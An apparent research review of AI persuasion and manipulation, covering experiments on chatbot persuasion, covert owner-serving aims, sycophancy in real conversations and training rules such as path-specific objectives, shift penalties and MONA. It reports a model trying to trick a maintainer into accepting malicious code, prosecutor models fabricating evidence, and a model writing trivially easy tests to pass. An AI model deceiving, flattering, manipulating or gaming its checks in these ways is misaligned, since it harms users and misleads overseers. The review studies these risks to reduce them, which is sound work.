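The last experiment used four models that were among the most capable at the time. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A capable assistant can evidently be hard to use for this purpose, but Costello and colleagues note that the other three models show this doesn't happen by default.

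### What makes a chatbot persuasive

AI models seem to persuade people mainly with facts, or at least claims that look like facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that more than 42,000 people in the UK took part, and that a conversation moved their attitudes by about 10 points out of 100 on average.

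Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Telling the model to fill its answers with information worked particularly well, while tailoring them to each person made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

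*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the same explanation by removing facts from chatbots' arguments against conspiracy theories. Of the variations tried, only an instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument clearly weakened the effect. A chatbot told to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive used 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, but was not detectably less effective. Since 588 words carry about 1,500 bits, a limit on bandwidth would have to be much tighter than this to protect anyone.

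Facts also help explain why chatbots now beat the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes AI systems competing against elite debaters, including four world champions. The systems won mainly by supplying more information, and they also persuaded people to give more real money to charity. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts AI's lead over elite debaters and professional canvassers at about 5 points.

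Much of this research comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants, and likewise concludes that AI can outperform human experts in short text conversations. It also describes an incident outside these studies, in which a model working on a cyber security challenge tried to trick the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. Nobody had asked the model for its opinion or told it to persuade anyone.

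People respond to evidence, which is encouraging for the process criterion, but they can't check that evidence as they read, which is a problem for it. Good advice and skilful propaganda both consist largely of relevant facts. If Nadia's assistant gives her fifteen facts about dementia care instead of two, she will reasonably be more impressed, even though she still won't know about the pension.

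### Hidden and open persuasion

Participants in most of these experiments agreed to discuss a particular topic. In November 2026, the political scientist Joshua Kalla reported what happened when a chatbot secretly argued with people who were using it for their own purposes.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of these groups then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the one open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent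 to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Under the process criterion, the stealth chatbot is clearly worse. Its users had no reason to think it was taking sides, so they couldn't allow for its bias or look for the arguments it omitted. But the open conversation had about ten times the effect, so anyone who judges influence by its results has more reason to examine the open conversation. Its larger effect isn't necessarily harmful, since its arguments may have been good.

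The experiment doesn't show that persuasion works less well when it is hidden, because the groups didn't have equal exposure to the arguments. Everyone in the open group had a whole conversation about the policy, while people in the stealth group met the arguments only if they happened to raise the topic. If hidden arguments worked exactly as well as open ones but only one user in ten mentioned the policy, the average shift would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. The shift would be the same if every user discussed the policy at length and hidden arguments were a tenth as effective.

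Kalla concludes that experiments that assign people to openly persuasive conversations with chatbots probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations. That would also apply to his earlier work. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

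*Just the Facts* is a fairer test of covertness, because it changed what people knew while keeping the conversation much the same. Some participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points. That is an estimated 1.8 points less than it would have fallen without the announcement, but the uncertainty ranges from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more. Telling people therefore had no detectable effect on how much the AI persuaded them, although the experiment can't rule out a moderate reduction.

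Warnings can help protect people against AI political persuasion, however. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gave some participants a general warning before they talked to a model that was trying to change their minds, and in one study it told others about the model's specific motives as well. Perhaps a warning makes people more suspicious than a plain announcement does. It may also matter that the chatbots in *Just the Facts* were arguing against conspiracy theories, mostly with good evidence, which is no weaker when the listener knows why the chatbot has brought it up.

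Other experiments have tested hidden aims in conversations more like Nadia's. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. One question they could ask was whether to spend more time on a career or on improving their quality of life. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that served the system's owner, such as selling something or encouraging overwork, and in others it had one meant to benefit the user. The well-meant influence could be legitimate under the outcome criterion, but both kinds need defending under the process criterion, because the user didn't know about the aim in either case.

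An assistant with a hidden aim seems able to influence people almost as well without obvious tricks. Shen and colleagues found that the manipulative tactics detected by automated tests didn't predict how much people's beliefs changed. They also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people shifted towards harmful financial and emotional choices after talking to a model with a hidden objective. A model given only the objective was nearly as effective as one given explicit psychological strategies. Without making Nadia feel guilty, an assistant meant to keep her at work could give her sensible-sounding advice that favours staying.

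Companies have a commercial motive to build assistants like this. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, and the assistants' promotion of these books influenced what people chose. Choosing a slightly worse e-book does little harm, but a care agency could pay for the same kind of promotion when Nadia asks about her father.

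### Flattery in real conversations

Flattery is harder to study in an experiment, because it depends on what people bring to the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* instead examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that they could disempower the user, for example by distorting the user's beliefs or replacing the user's own value judgements. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases. These were considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the category that includes Nadia's question.

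A small proportion can still be a lot of people. If 900 million people each had one conversation a week and one in 10,000 of those conversations was severe, there would be 90,000 severe cases a week.

In some of these conversations, Claude enthusiastically agreed with users who thought they were being persecuted or had some grand identity. In others, it passed definitive moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's description, or wrote entire personal messages that users then appeared to send word for word. If Nadia mentions that her brother hasn't offered to help, for example, a flattering assistant could tell her that he is selfish and draft the text message that ends their relationship, without having heard his side.

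Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. This is a serious problem for an outcome criterion based on immediate approval, and for developers who train on such ratings. The ratings don't show that flattery caused the approval. People may be pleased when an assistant does exactly what they ask, and writing a whole message for someone is often just helpful. The transcripts also don't show what happened to the users afterwards, so they are evidence only of the potential for disempowerment.

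Costello and colleagues' experiments give weaker evidence on the same point. In the first two, people thought the chatbot that argued for their conspiracy theory was more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. This may be because they already half believed the theory. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the models had followed their instructions, people rated the chatbots that argued against the theories slightly higher, so they evidently don't always prefer the assistant that agrees with them.

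### Relying on the assistant

Even a fair reply can have too much influence if the reader doesn't question it. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to another participant and others to an AI, though a language model wrote all the replies. People argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI, and the replies persuaded them more.

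Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in arguing with something that couldn't change its mind. Not arguing is a reasonable way to save effort if the purpose is to win, but arguing is also how people find out whether a claim is sound. If Nadia's brother told her to leave her job, she would probably ask him who was going to pay her mortgage, but she might not bother to ask the assistant if it gave the same advice.

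Advice can also change what people do without improving their understanding. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant mostly recommended spending less. Its advice changed both planned and actual spending, but people's understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

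That isn't necessarily a failure of process, because trust in a reliable adviser can be sensitive to reasons, as trust in an honest friend is. Nadia can rely on the assistant this way for the rules on pensions. It is less clear that she can take its word for how much her father should matter to her, because she has no track record to show whether it answers such questions well.

Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, reports that over time people in AISI's studies sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. This is the finding closest to a change in what people want. Attachment was strongest when the AI showed a moderate level of interest in forming a relationship, rather than the highest level.

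If someone increasingly wants a thing while getting less and less out of it, the desire doesn't seem to be tracking the reasons for it. This kind of evidence was missing for loot boxes. It makes companionship a stronger candidate for illegitimate influence than most of the political persuasion in these experiments, even though the companionship didn't involve arguing for anything. Still, someone can crave company without a change in what they care about, just as a smoker can crave cigarettes without valuing smoking.

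### From beliefs to values

None of these experiments measured a lasting change in values. Kalla and Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes to policies. Costello and colleagues and *Just the Facts* measured belief in conspiracy theories. Shen and colleagues came closer to ordinary life but also asked about beliefs, such as whether "overworking can improve life outcomes". *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the results to behaviour, which can also change while values stay the same. The moral judgements in Teng and colleagues' experiment are probably the closest to values, but they were ratings of a few particular acts.

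Values may move less than beliefs, because chatbots persuade mainly with facts, and facts about dementia care can't settle how much Nadia should care about her career. People have also usually held their values longer than their opinions on an economic policy. But a change in values may be harder to undo. Costello and colleagues could correct their participants because the chatbots had made false claims. If a one-sided reply leads Nadia to think of ambition as rather selfish, there may be no false claim to correct.

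The political evidence may also make advice look safer than it is. Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has had little visible effect outside experiments because experiments guarantee attention that real persuaders rarely get. He mentions a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections in which chatbots texted voters and only 1.7% replied. Simon also considers getting attention one of the main obstacles. But Nadia started the conversation herself, wants an answer, and may come back with more questions every week until she decides. She would give the assistant about as much attention as the people in Kalla's open conversation gave theirs, and she wouldn't know if it favoured one answer.

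## Training rules that limit incentives or the size of a change

Penalising an assistant whenever it changes the values of people like Nadia for the worse could stop it from steering them, but someone has to judge which changes are for the worse. Some training rules avoid that judgement by removing the reward a system can earn from changing people. Others limit how far people's values may move in any direction. Researchers developed both mainly for recommender systems, so most of the evidence comes from simulated users.

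### Delicate states and control incentives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. People don't agree on how to rank political beliefs, and even if they did, it might be wrong to reward a recommender according to that ranking. A system that tried to change those beliefs could also do a lot of harm.

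Leaving beliefs out of the reward isn't enough to protect them. A recommender rewarded only for clicks can still gain by changing beliefs, because beliefs affect clicks. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) calls this a *control incentive*. The paper's example is a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. She can have a control incentive over attendance, because her decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. She has none over illness, which also affects attendance, because her decision doesn't affect who falls ill. In general, a system can have a control incentive over something only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward.

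### Scoring actions with the user's taste on its default path

A *path-specific objective* counts only the reward an action earns through permitted causal paths. Farquhar and colleagues forbid the paths that run through the delicate state. For a recommender, a developer scores each action as if the person's preferences had developed as they would have after some default action. Let Z_a be how the preferences develop after action *a*, and let ā be the default action. Ordinary training maximises the expected value of U(a, Z_a), the total reward. Training on the path-specific objective maximises the expected value of U(a, Z_ā) instead.

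Suppose a recommender can show a user item A or item B. Item A earns 3 points now and, because it changes the user's taste, 5 points later. Item B earns 4 points now and 2 later. If the user's taste had stayed on its default path, either item would have earned 2 points later.

| | Reward now | Later reward | Ordinary total | Later reward with default taste | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
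| Item A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Item B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Under ordinary training, A scores 8 and B scores 6, so A is favored. The path-specific objective doesn't count the 3 points A gained by changing the user's taste, so A's score drops to 5 and B ranks higher.

A system trained this way can still respond when the delicate state changes for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person in, for a reward of 10. The path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still in the way, so the agent takes the long route for a reward of 1. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short route. A recommender could likewise offer jazz to someone who had come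 to love it through a friend, but it wouldn't get any credit for creating that taste itself.

This is a channel rule, but unlike a rule about electrodes or bandwidth, it defines the channel as the causal path to the reward, whatever the medium. Clicks count toward the reward if a video earns them because the user already likes such things, but not if it earns them later by changing what the user likes. Both kinds of clicks can come from the same video on the same screen.

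The rule also applies regardless of how the taste changed. It removes the reward both for converting Bob with conspiracy theories and for getting Daniel to listen attentively until he appreciates jazz, so it doesn't distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence. It only takes away one motive for influencing people, though that might still prevent a good deal of manipulation.

### A test on simulated readers

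Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The incentive to change users comes from the step that copies the most successful recommenders, so Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used to choose which ones to copy. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the site, because they thought it fine to win loyalty through good service.

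They tried three versions of the default path. In the first, users' interests developed as they would under random recommendations. In the second, each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step. In the third, interests stayed as they were at the start. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, averaged over 100 runs, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. As intended, loyalty changed about as fast as before. Training took less than 15% longer.

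Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which kept moving recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but did worse over time. It eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and the accurate ones changed their users more.

The path-specific objective didn't stop the drift either. Even random recommendations changed the simulated users' interests somewhat, because they became more interested in whatever they saw. A recommender that predicts well shows people the same topics repeatedly, so it changes their interests faster, whether or not it has an incentive to.

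### Side effects and missing measurements

The example with two items shows the same problem if item A earns 5 points now instead of 3. A would then score higher under the path-specific objective, by 7 to 6, so the system would choose it and the user's taste would change as much as under ordinary training. The change in taste would no longer be the system's reason for choosing A, but that might not reassure the user much.

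The rule therefore protects people only if their preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots, but survives random fumbling or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to sway them in many directions. The small effects in the field experiments on feeds fit that suggestion, although the experiments lasted months at most.

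But Farquhar and colleagues also describe how stability could fail. The posts that most interest a man, given his present views, might be the ones that would radicalise him. A recommender rewarded only for appealing to his present interests would still show him those posts. Farquhar and colleagues add that an example can prove a state unstable, but that proving a state stable seems hard.

Derek's case has a similar structure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* groups path-specific objectives with its "natural shifts" objective, which pushes Derek into poetry and, as a side effect, makes him hate it.

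The path-specific score is also hard to estimate. A company can show A to some users and B to others and compare their later clicks, but it can't show someone A and have their taste develop as if they had seen B. For effects more than one step ahead, no experiment can determine the score without further assumptions, because a single event can lie on both a permitted and a forbidden path. Suppose a good recommendation brings a woman back to the site the next day. Clicks that result directly from her visit should count, but the visit also shows her more posts that change her taste, and clicks that result from that change shouldn't count. The developer needs to know how often she would click if she had come back but her taste had developed as if she had seen the default item, even though she might not have come back after seeing that item. Developers can work this out in a simulation, where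 they can set each variable, but the answer depends on how accurate the simulation is.

### What happens to teaching

Training that removes an AI's incentive to influence people also removes its incentive to help them through influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) points out that an agent trained this way won't deceive the person giving it feedback, but also won't persuade, teach or coordinate with them.

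They demonstrate this with two small games. In one, a player who is usually strong but occasionally weak can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees the choice decides whether to attack. With ordinary training, the player learned always to defend, which fooled the opponent whenever the player was weak. When the researchers cut the path from the player's choice to the opponent's decision, the player learned the honest strategy of retreating when weak.

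In the other game, one player sees a number and reports it to a second player, who bets on what it is. The first player normally earns something when the bet is right, but one time in ten can earn more by causing a particular wrong bet. Cutting the path from the report to the bet removed the first player's reason to lie, but also its only reason to report anything, so it learned nothing.

An AI tutor rewarded for pupils' exam results would likewise gain nothing by explaining a subject well if the designer treated their understanding as delicate. The designer could instead treat only the pupils' values as delicate and let the tutor earn reward by improving their understanding. That would work for long division, but a good literature teacher also hopes that pupils will come to care about books, and the rule would give no credit for that. Understanding and values also can't always be separated.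 If Nadia learns what caring for someone with dementia involves, understanding the choice better may lead her to care more about her career or about her father.

Sahbane and colleagues also tried an alternative called shielding, in which a program checks each new strategy and rejects it if it is deceptive. The player in the second game then learned to report the number honestly. But the check requires a judgement about *how* one player influences the other, and the aim had been to avoid such judgements. Shielding also needed an honest strategy to start from and had to test every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games.

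### Penalising shifts from a baseline

Since a system can change people without any incentive to do so, another approach is to penalise the change itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, don't try to define good changes in taste. They choose some changes that they trust not to be too harmful, which they call safe shifts, and treat departures from these as suspect. They measure the departure with this formula:

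D = Σₜ E[r(xₜ, uₜ) − r(xₜ, vₜ)]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step *t*, uₜ is the user's taste under the recommender, vₜ is the taste the user would have had on the safe path, and r(x, u) is how much someone with taste *u* values item *x*. If Finley watches ten jazz clips and values each at 0.9 now, but would have valued each at 0.2 without ever using the site, the distance is 10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7.

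The measure can miss large changes because it depends only on the items the user picked. If the site had also put Finley off opera and then never showed any, the distance would still be 7.

Carroll and colleagues used two safe paths, one where people keep their initial tastes and one where their tastes develop as they would under random recommendations. The training objective values the chosen items by the user's current taste, by their initial taste and by the taste they would have under random recommendations, then adds the three values. Apart from a constant factor, this equals ordinary engagement minus a third of the distance from each safe path.

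The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose tastes followed a model from economics in which people drift towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could gain by moving people towards those tastes. A recommender that planned ahead without a penalty did this, and users who had started with similar tastes ended up clustered around tastes far from their original ones. The table compares this recommender with a penalised version.

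| Whose taste scores the chosen items | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user's under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, users watched things that would have had negative value for them by either safe standard. The penalty also worked better than limiting an unpenalised recommender to looking one step ahead, which gave a sum of 9.69.

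The penalised recommender was trained to increase the sum, so the rise in the sum shows that the training worked but can't show that users were better off. Carroll and colleagues judged whether users were better off partly by how their tastes had changed. Engagement also fell by about 30%. They describe this drop as slight, but a company that depends on advertising revenue might disagree.

A real platform can't see its users' tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 short histories of simulated clicks. Recommenders trained against this model behaved similarly. The model estimated a sum of 7.17 for the recommender without the penalty, more than double the true value of 3.36, but still ranked the penalised recommender well above the unpenalised one. This is encouraging, although the researchers assumed they knew how tastes lead to clicks. Inference still worked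 fairly well when this assumption was somewhat wrong, but they expect real people to be more complicated, since people's tastes also depend on what they believe about the world.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* proposes a firm limit instead of a penalty. A penalty lets a system make a large change if the gain in engagement is large enough, while a limit rules the change out. For each time *t*, Kanwal and Tran define Δ(t) as the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI system and their expected preferences under a baseline. Their *bounded-influence constraint* has two parts:

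- The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed a budget *B*.
- Δ(t) must not exceed a cap δ_max at any time.

Because the rule sums the shift over every step, lasting changes use up more of the budget. With a budget of 30, a shift of 1 unit that lasts 40 steps is too much, but a shift of 5 units that disappears after five steps is allowed if the cap permits it. This suits a concern with lasting value change. But any permanent change, however small and welcome, will eventually exhaust the budget, so the length of the period matters a lot. If developers started a new period every month and measured from people's values at that point, a system could use its full budget twelve times a year.

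Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at each moment. With a cap of 5, the rule allows someone's preferences to jump by 5 units overnight, but a drift of 0.1 units a day breaks it after 50 days. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

Comparing expected preferences can also hide large changes. If a feed has an even chance of pushing a moderate voter far to the left or equally far to the right, the voter's expected position doesn't move and Δ(t) can be zero. The constraint would then allow a system that polarised everyone who used it. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging would fix this.

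Kanwal and Tran present their constraint as a sketch. They haven't tested it, and they leave the budget, the cap and the measure of distance for others to choose. They also combine it with four other conditions, including that the system shouldn't make people's factual errors worse. That condition would rule out the false "no" about the father's letters, which a limit on the size of a change would allow if the woman's feelings shifted only a little.

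### Choosing the baseline

Both kinds of rule compare people with what they would otherwise have become, so the choice of baseline largely determines what the rules forbid. Using people's initial values as the baseline risks reward lock-in, where the system acts to keep people's tastes static. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this risk and don't want such a system.

The proposal's ideal baseline is the tastes people would develop if they could see everything on offer and fully control how their tastes changed. Its practical substitute is the tastes they would develop under random recommendations, which at least aren't chosen to serve any aim. But if a third of a site's videos promote conspiracy theories, about a third of the random recommendations will too, and the rule will count their effect on a user as natural.

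Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the setting, and might be minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in education. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. This seems right, but it brings back the judgement that the rule was supposed to avoid. Someone who chooses between an inspiring tutor and a dull one as the baseline is deciding how much pupils' values ought to change. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

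A shift penalty would also discourage a system from showing Elsa the evidence against her cult, since leaving would change her values enormously.

### Applying the rules to language models

A shift penalty for an AI assistant would need an estimate of each user's values, which are hard to estimate from conversations. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants keep up with users' changing preferences, explains that nobody observes a user's preferences directly in natural conversation, and that the same history can fit several accounts of how they changed. The test therefore uses invented users with known preferences and conversations generated from them. A developer who trained on real conversations might penalise an assistant for a change that never happened, or miss one that did.

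Removing an incentive is easier because it doesn't require measuring anyone's values. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model so that each step earned only its immediate reward, which could include an overseer's opinion of how useful the step would be later. They prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary training creates an incentive to control all of them.

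In one of their experiments, the model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. After ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its programs passed them while often failing better tests that it hadn't seen. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones. The tests have a similar role to a user's values in the earlier examples, because the system can lower the standard used to judge what comes next, although this experiment didn't involve any person's values.

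MONA leaves the model with an incentive to sway whoever rates the current step, so it doesn't prevent sycophancy, which can happen in a single reply. Ratings may also favour sycophantic replies. In an experiment with 360 artificial prompts, *Who's in Charge?* found that a scoring model sometimes rated replies that could disempower the user above better alternatives. The paper suggests making users' empowerment an explicit part of the reward.

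A limit on the size of a change could even favour flattery. Nadia was already inclined to leave her job, so a reply that praises her instincts might barely change her values. The balanced reply might make her rethink how much her work means to her, which is a much larger change.

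## Training rules that judge how a model persuades

A training rule could favour the balanced reply to Nadia over the flattering one if it judged how each reply persuades her instead of how much it changes her. That would apply the process criterion directly. Developers could have people or another model label illegitimate methods of persuasion, then penalise the model for using them in training. They could also write guidelines on which methods are acceptable and train the model to follow those guidelines.

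### Rewarding belief change alone

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models as prosecutors to find out what happens without such a rule. They used the records of 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In each game, the prosecutor had a list of evidence that the juror, a larger language model, couldn't see. The prosecutor made three arguments, and after each one the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the overall rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The researchers instructed it to be honest about what it presented.

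The main prosecutors were small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Wei and colleagues tested them on 100 trials held out of training, with a stubborn juror whose belief started at 10%, so the largest possible shift was 0.90. Training raised the smaller model's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86, and the larger model's from 0.37 to 0.86. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

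In one trial over a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a confession in a defendant's handwriting and a pub's surveillance video that it said showed the defendants entering the house at 8:17 p.m. Neither was in the evidence, and the collection ends decades before surveillance video existed.

Models trained on the stubborn juror fabricated more. After training, nearly all games with that juror contained a fabrication, compared with 73% when the juror began at 50%. If people had the same effect on a model, the most sceptical listeners would hear the most invented evidence. Fabrication also carried over to two games the models hadn't trained on, in which they played a house seller and a nutritionist.

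Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games, allowing for differences between cases, models and prompts. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and dictating the juror's conclusion were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief, but logical argument, an honest method, was also associated with one. The reward gave the same credit for a belief however the prosecutor had produced it, so indifference in Klenk's sense was built into the training.

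Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their invented claims were true, models with more training labelled more of them true, especially when asked mid-trial. The juror gets false evidence either way. Models taught to recognise fabrications learned to do so almost perfectly, but still used about as many bad strategies as before.

### Putting a price on bad strategies

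Wei and colleagues adapted an existing list of persuasion strategies to label what the prosecutors did. It has 42 entries, of which they count 31 as acceptable, including citing evidence, telling stories and helping people reflect on their own reasons. They call the other 11 misaligned and divide them into two groups:

- *Distortive strategies* are false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours.
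- *Coercive strategies* are threats, social punishment, discouragement, creating dependency, impersonating an authority, "belief coercion" and "procedural manipulation". Belief coercion means dictating what the juror should believe, for example by announcing that guilt is now over 90% likely. Procedural manipulation means misstating the rules of the decision, such as who has the burden of proof.

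Before training with rewards, putting the whole list in the prompt, with definitions and an instruction to use only the acceptable strategies, reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Adding clean examples increased the reductions to 45.1% and 16.4%. These examples were 614 games played by GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, in which the labelling model had found nothing misaligned. Once training rewarded belief alone, the models quickly went back to misaligned strategies, although those that had seen the clean examples stayed somewhat better.

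Penalties had a more lasting effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned strategy that the labelling model found in a game. The table shows the changes after 200 steps of training.

| Training | Model | Misaligned strategies per game | Shift in juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and penalties | 4 billion | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Guidance and penalties | 8 billion | −55.3% | +26.0% |
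| Guidance, clean examples and penalties | 4 billion | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Guidance, clean examples and penalties | 8 billion | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Combining all three gave the best results, balancing persuasiveness and good conduct about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5. The combination shifted beliefs less than training on belief alone, which had raised the shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. Most of the improvement was in coercive strategies, while distortive ones were harder to remove.

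The size of the penalty matters. In an invented example, a prosecutor shifts the juror's belief by 0.50 if it argues honestly and by 0.86 if it makes six fabrications. The fabrications gain it 0.36, or 0.06 each, so honesty earns the higher reward only if the penalty for each one is more than 0.06. If the labelling model catches only half of them, the penalty for each one it catches has to be more than 0.12, and no penalty can deter fabrications that it never catches.

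Wei and colleagues' penalty instead counts types of misaligned strategy, so six fabrications reduce the reward by 0.3, the same as one. In the example, the dishonest prosecutor would still get 0.56, more than 0.50. Its reward would fall below 0.50 only if it also used a second type of misaligned strategy, which would bring it down to 0.26. This may partly explain why distortive strategies were so persistent. Penalizing each fabrication would fix this, but if the penalty were very high, a model might avoid true statements that the labelling model could mistake for fabrications.

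### What the labels miss

Persuasion is unusually easy to label in the Old Bailey game because everything the prosecutor may cite is on a numbered list. Even so, Wei and colleagues found that a model couldn't reliably identify fabrications when simply asked to. They had to give it the list and make it sort the prosecutor's claims into categories. Labeling would be harder in a case like Nadia's, because nobody has a complete list of the facts that bear on whether she should leave her job.

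The labelling instructions also leave gaps, because they tell the model not to count doubtful cases or statements about what is absent, such as "no witness saw", as fabrications. The second exclusion makes sense in a courtroom, where prosecutors often point out what the defence hasn't shown. But the false "no" about the father's letters is a statement about what is absent, so it might go uncounted.

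None of the labels covers omission. With the penalties in place, a prosecutor argued the case of the sailor's bag again, and after two rounds the juror's belief in the defendants' guilt had reached 82%. The prosecutor cited no confession or video this time, but in those two rounds never mentioned the testimony of Mrs Ackerman, who said she had carried the bag into the front room herself. The juror knew that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence and could allow for that, but Nadia would have no such warning about an assistant that left out her pension.

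Any list of persuasion strategies is only a proxy for whether people can respond to reasons. Wei and colleagues' acceptable strategies include time pressure and priming, which they describe as subtle and often unconscious. Priming is close to a standard example of bypassing someone's reasoning. They classify a prosecutor's announcement that guilt is now 90% likely as misaligned, but a human juror could easily dismiss it.

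The juror was also a model, and Wei and colleagues told it that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. It had little reason to doubt a surveillance video in a trial from before the First World War, which most people would doubt. A prosecutor trained on human jurors might fabricate less, or learn to fabricate more plausibly. The results were similar when the juror was a model from another company, DeepSeek, but that doesn't show how people would react.

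A model can avoid penalties either by behaving better or by finding misconduct that the labelling model overlooks. The same Qwen model acted as juror, decided the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies afterwards, so its count can't show which happened. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, some played by prosecutors after 100 steps of training with penalties. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the reviewers saw the model's verdicts before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

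### Tactics and their effects on people

Labels like these would be more useful if they also predicted how much people change. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the company's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In some conversations, the researchers told the model to pursue its goal with manipulative tactics. In the others, they didn't mention such tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

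The researchers counted uses of eight tactics in the conversations about policy, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of those from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or agreed to sign a petition. Both were more persuasive than the cards.

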